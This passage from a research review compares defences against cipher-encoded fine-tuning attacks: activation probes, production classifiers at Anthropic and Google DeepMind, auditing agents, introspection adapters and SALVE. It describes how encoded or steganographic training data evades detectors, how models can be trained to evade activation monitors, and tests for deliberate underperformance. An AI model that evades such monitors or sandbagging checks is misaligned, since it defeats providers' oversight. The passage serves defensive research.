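| Adjacent swap | Reordered letters | 64.2% | 98.9% |

On plain text the probe reached 99.90%. (The paper's summary puts the best cipher result at 98.85%, slightly below the 98.94% in its own table.)

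The same probe, applied to the same encoded text, was not much better than guessing until the model learned the cipher. This suggests that the probe depends on the meaning the model decodes, because a probe that reacted to strange-looking text should have done about as well before the model learned the cipher as after. Consistent with this explanation, a version of the probe trained only on English scored 99.66% on other languages, against 99.88% on English.

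The argument works only if the harmless requests were also in cipher, so that a probe could not succeed just by detecting the cipher. The paper's appendix describes applying each cipher to "user-turn text" but doesn't state that this included the harmless requests. The scores suggest that it did. If the harmless requests had been left in English, probes on the original model would only have had to tell ciphertext from English, and scores of roughly 57% to 67% across all five ciphers and all four probe types would be odd for such an easy task. If the harmless requests were in cipher, the test provides the comparison between harmful and harmless enciphered requests that CIFR lacks.

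A probe can pick up the meaning of a text without detecting whether it is harmful, however. The plain-text score of 99.90% is above the probe's 98.21% average on the paper's two biology test sets, so the cipher test probably used the easier set, which contrasts attacks with everyday chats. A probe could do well on that set by recognising biology. The harder set contains both harmful and harmless biological conversations, and the probe did much worse on it at low false positive rates. In plain text, most of the probes in the study also flagged harmless questions about a game in which the player spreads a disease.

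The result looks better than CIFR's for a probe trained only on plain text, which Youstra and colleagues described as having limited ability on unfamiliar ciphers. The two findings may still be compatible, because CIFR reported accuracy at a threshold, not AUROC. If encoding lowers every score by a similar amount, AUROC stays high, but many harmful requests fall below a threshold chosen for plain text. He and colleagues give no detection rate at a fixed threshold for the ciphers, so a provider can't tell how many attacks their probe would catch. Their training data also included attacks that disguise their wording, which may have improved the probe's results.

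All five ciphers in the study work on individual characters, so none is steganographic. CIFR's probe had an advantage over the other defences only on steganographic ciphers. The researchers describe teaching the ciphers with ordinary conversations but mention no further training on harmful answers. A complete attack includes that step, which could change the activations more.

### Probes in commercial systems

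Two papers from January 2026 show that probes need little enough computation to run on every request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about eight billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

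Anthropic's probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million, including any real attacks. CIFR's probe would raise about 5,000 false alarms per million at its standard threshold. The second stage probably accounts for some of the difference, since the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The system used 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous safeguards. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

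Google DeepMind's experience is similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes were about as accurate as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further. Google has since deployed probes in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so the team had to redesign them.

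Neither company reports running its probes on models that customers had fine-tuned, so their results are evidence about cost and false alarms rather than about ciphers. They still make the result from He and colleagues more useful. If one probe works on many fine-tuned versions of a model, a provider does not have to train a new one for each customer.

### Attackers who train against the probe

*Trojan-Speak* (Sel et al., ICML 2026) found that text classifiers failed against cipher-trained models, while activation-based detectors remained effective even when the model was trained to evade them. This is the most encouraging evidence so far on adaptive attacks, which CIFR did not include.

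There are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. He and colleagues warn that their study did not test attackers who optimise against the probe, and that a sophisticated attacker might weaken its signal. Sel and He worked on both papers, so the good result and the warning come from overlapping teams. They also cite *Neural Chameleons* (2025), in which McGuinness and colleagues report that language models can learn to evade activation monitors they were not trained against. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. Those attackers only wrote prompts, and retraining the model gives an attacker more influence over the activations.

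### An agent that audits the whole job

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Fine-tuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) argues that pointwise detection, which judges each training example or request alone, has a basic limit because an attacker can build a harmful dataset from examples that each look harmless. A provider can respond by judging the whole fine-tuning job before releasing the model.

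Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used Claude Sonnet 4 as an agent to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent could read the training data and question both the original and the fine-tuned model. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tested it on eight malicious fine-tunes, two of which used ciphers, and five benign ones. They audited each fine-tune 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of malicious jobs and 100 of benign jobs.

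With every tool available, the agent flagged 90 of the 160 audits of malicious jobs (56.2%) and one of the 100 audits of benign jobs, a false positive rate of 1%. Raising the threshold enough to avoid that one false positive would reduce detection to ten audits (6.2%), so the detection rate is very sensitive to a single benign audit.

| Tools available to the agent | Caught at 0% false positives | Caught at 1% | AUROC |
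|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 56.3% |
| Standard safety test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 76.1% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 84.9% |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 78.8% |
| Data, questioning and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 84.9% |
| Data, questioning and summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 83.3% |
| Data, questioning and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 86.5% |
| Data, questioning, adapted test and summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 81.1% |
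| All of these plus running code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 81.1% |

Questioning the models alone was almost useless, because the agent lacked information about what would trigger the bad behaviour, which the training data provided. With the adapted test, the agent could then rewrite 330 standard harmful prompts to match the data, for example by encoding them in the customer's cipher. Summaries of the full dataset helped it find a small amount of harmful data among many harmless examples.

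More tools did not always help. The tool set with the adapted test but no summaries or code had the highest AUROC and caught 45.3% of attacks with no false alarms, so a provider that most wants to avoid flagging legitimate customers might prefer it.

The agent detected both cipher attacks in at least some audits. It worked out the code from the training examples, sent the fine-tuned model encoded harmful questions and decoded the answers. This approach improves on the frontier monitor in CIFR, which never saw the training data. The agent had more difficulty encoding and decoding messages in ENDSPEAK, the steganographic cipher, so that attack was harder to detect.

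Some of the false alarms had a reasonable basis. A model trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very coherent. Another benign dataset contained insecure code for teaching purposes, which could also help an attacker. The agent gave the protein dataset high scores because it flagged the data as containing false medical information. It also found the kind of accidental damage that Qi and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca. A provider may want to know about such damage, but it is not evidence that the customer is malicious. A more persistent agent may raise more false alarms, since a good enough auditor can get even a benign model to misbehave.

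Repeating the audit catches many more malicious jobs. In one test, an agent read the conclusions of ten earlier audits before investigating further. Able only to read the training data and question both models, it caught 49.4% of malicious jobs with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job cost $120, so ten or more audits would still be affordable.

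Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably decode ciphers more reliably. It might also find more faults in benign models, so the detection rate at 1% false positives would not necessarily rise as much. An attacker could write training data to distract the auditor or persuade it that the job is safe. Egler and colleagues tried to distract it and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

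### Asking the model what it has learned

An auditing agent has to guess how to provoke bad behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to describe what fine-tuning has taught it. They fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model, teaching each one a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then train a single adapter, a small set of added parameters, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. A provider can attach the same adapter to a customer's model and ask it similar questions.

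The cipher test used nine models that answered encoded harmful requests but behaved normally in plain English. Another language model condensed each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Of the 45 runs, 26 (57.8%) succeeded, and seven of the nine models had at least one successful run. The correct guesses described a failure to refuse harmful requests and did not mention the cipher.

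This method needs the model's weights, which the provider has, and an adapter trained for the same base model. It does not need the customer's data, so it could help where privacy rules prevent inspection. But the cipher test did not measure false positives, because all nine models were malicious and the test included no model that had learned a cipher for harmless use.

That omission matters because the adapter often reports behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false positive rate, especially on the base model. In a separate test for deliberate underperformance, the adapter reported it in 33.0% of answers from models that did underperform deliberately and 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't. The adapter's training included no ciphers and no models trained to stop refusing, which makes a lucky guess less likely in the cipher test. But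 each run allows five guesses, and only a comparison with harmless models could show how often a guess would be correct by chance.

### Describing what encoded data teaches

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, start from the dataset. Their method, SALVE, searches for a written instruction that would make a model give the answers in the training data without any change to its weights. For n training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for the instruction s that minimises

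L(s) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, s)

where p is the probability that the model gives answer yᵢ to prompt xᵢ under instruction s. A lower L means that the instruction accounts for the data better. The researchers prove that if the same model produced the answers under a hidden instruction, no other instruction has a lower expected loss. Harmful cipher data usually has a different origin, so here the proof is a motivation and not a guarantee.

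Searching directly over sentences is difficult, so SALVE first learns a list of numbers that works as an instruction, then asks the model to put those numbers into words. SALVE builds the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that give the lowest L.

In an appendix, Hu and colleagues apply SALVE to three substitution ciphers and ENDSPEAK, using two open models with 14 and 31 billion parameters. They ran the search four times for each of the eight combinations of model and cipher. Every combination produced at least one text that a judging model classed as harmful instructions or as a reference to harmful topics. The same search on models that had not learned the cipher produced generic texts in all but one case. Like the before-and-after scores from He and colleagues, this result shows that the method depends on the model's ability to read the cipher.

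The second category is broad. With the larger model, many of the recovered texts were safety statements about refusing harmful requests, which counted as references to harmful topics. A provider that flagged such texts might also flag a customer who was training a model to refuse. The appendix does not measure how often SALVE wrongly flags harmless encoded datasets, such as those from a legitimate customer with a private code.

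SALVE needs the training data and the weights of a model that already knows the cipher. In the test, the researchers gave it the harmful data separately from the data that taught the cipher. A provider would have to separate the two sets itself, unless they arrived as separate jobs. With the sets separated, it could catch the attack before training on the harmful data.

### Why these scores do not form a ranking

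Set beside CIFR's 99.4%, an audit that catches 56.2% of attacks looks weak. But the percentages count different things.

| Method | What the score counts | Access the provider needs | Harmless comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFR's probe | Encoded harmful requests flagged | Activations | Plain-text requests to legitimate models |
| Auditing agent | Audits of malicious jobs flagged | Training data and both models' replies | Five benign jobs, none using a cipher |
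| Introspection adapter | Runs with a correct guess among five | Model weights | None in the cipher test |
| SALVE | Combinations with a suspicious text in four runs | Training data and model weights | None with harmless encoded data |

The audit figure also covers six attacks that do not use ciphers, including one based on number sequences with no visible sign of harm, so the paper's overall score does not measure performance on ciphers alone. The base models also differ, and neither the adapter's result nor SALVE's comes with a false positive rate for comparison.

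Mistakes by probes and audits also have different consequences. If a probe misses a harmful request, the attacker gets one harmful answer, and the probe can still catch the next request. If an audit misses a harmful fine-tuning job, the attacker gets a working model, and the provider can then stop it only by monitoring its use. A false alarm from a probe blocks or delays one request, while one from an audit can make a customer lose the whole job.
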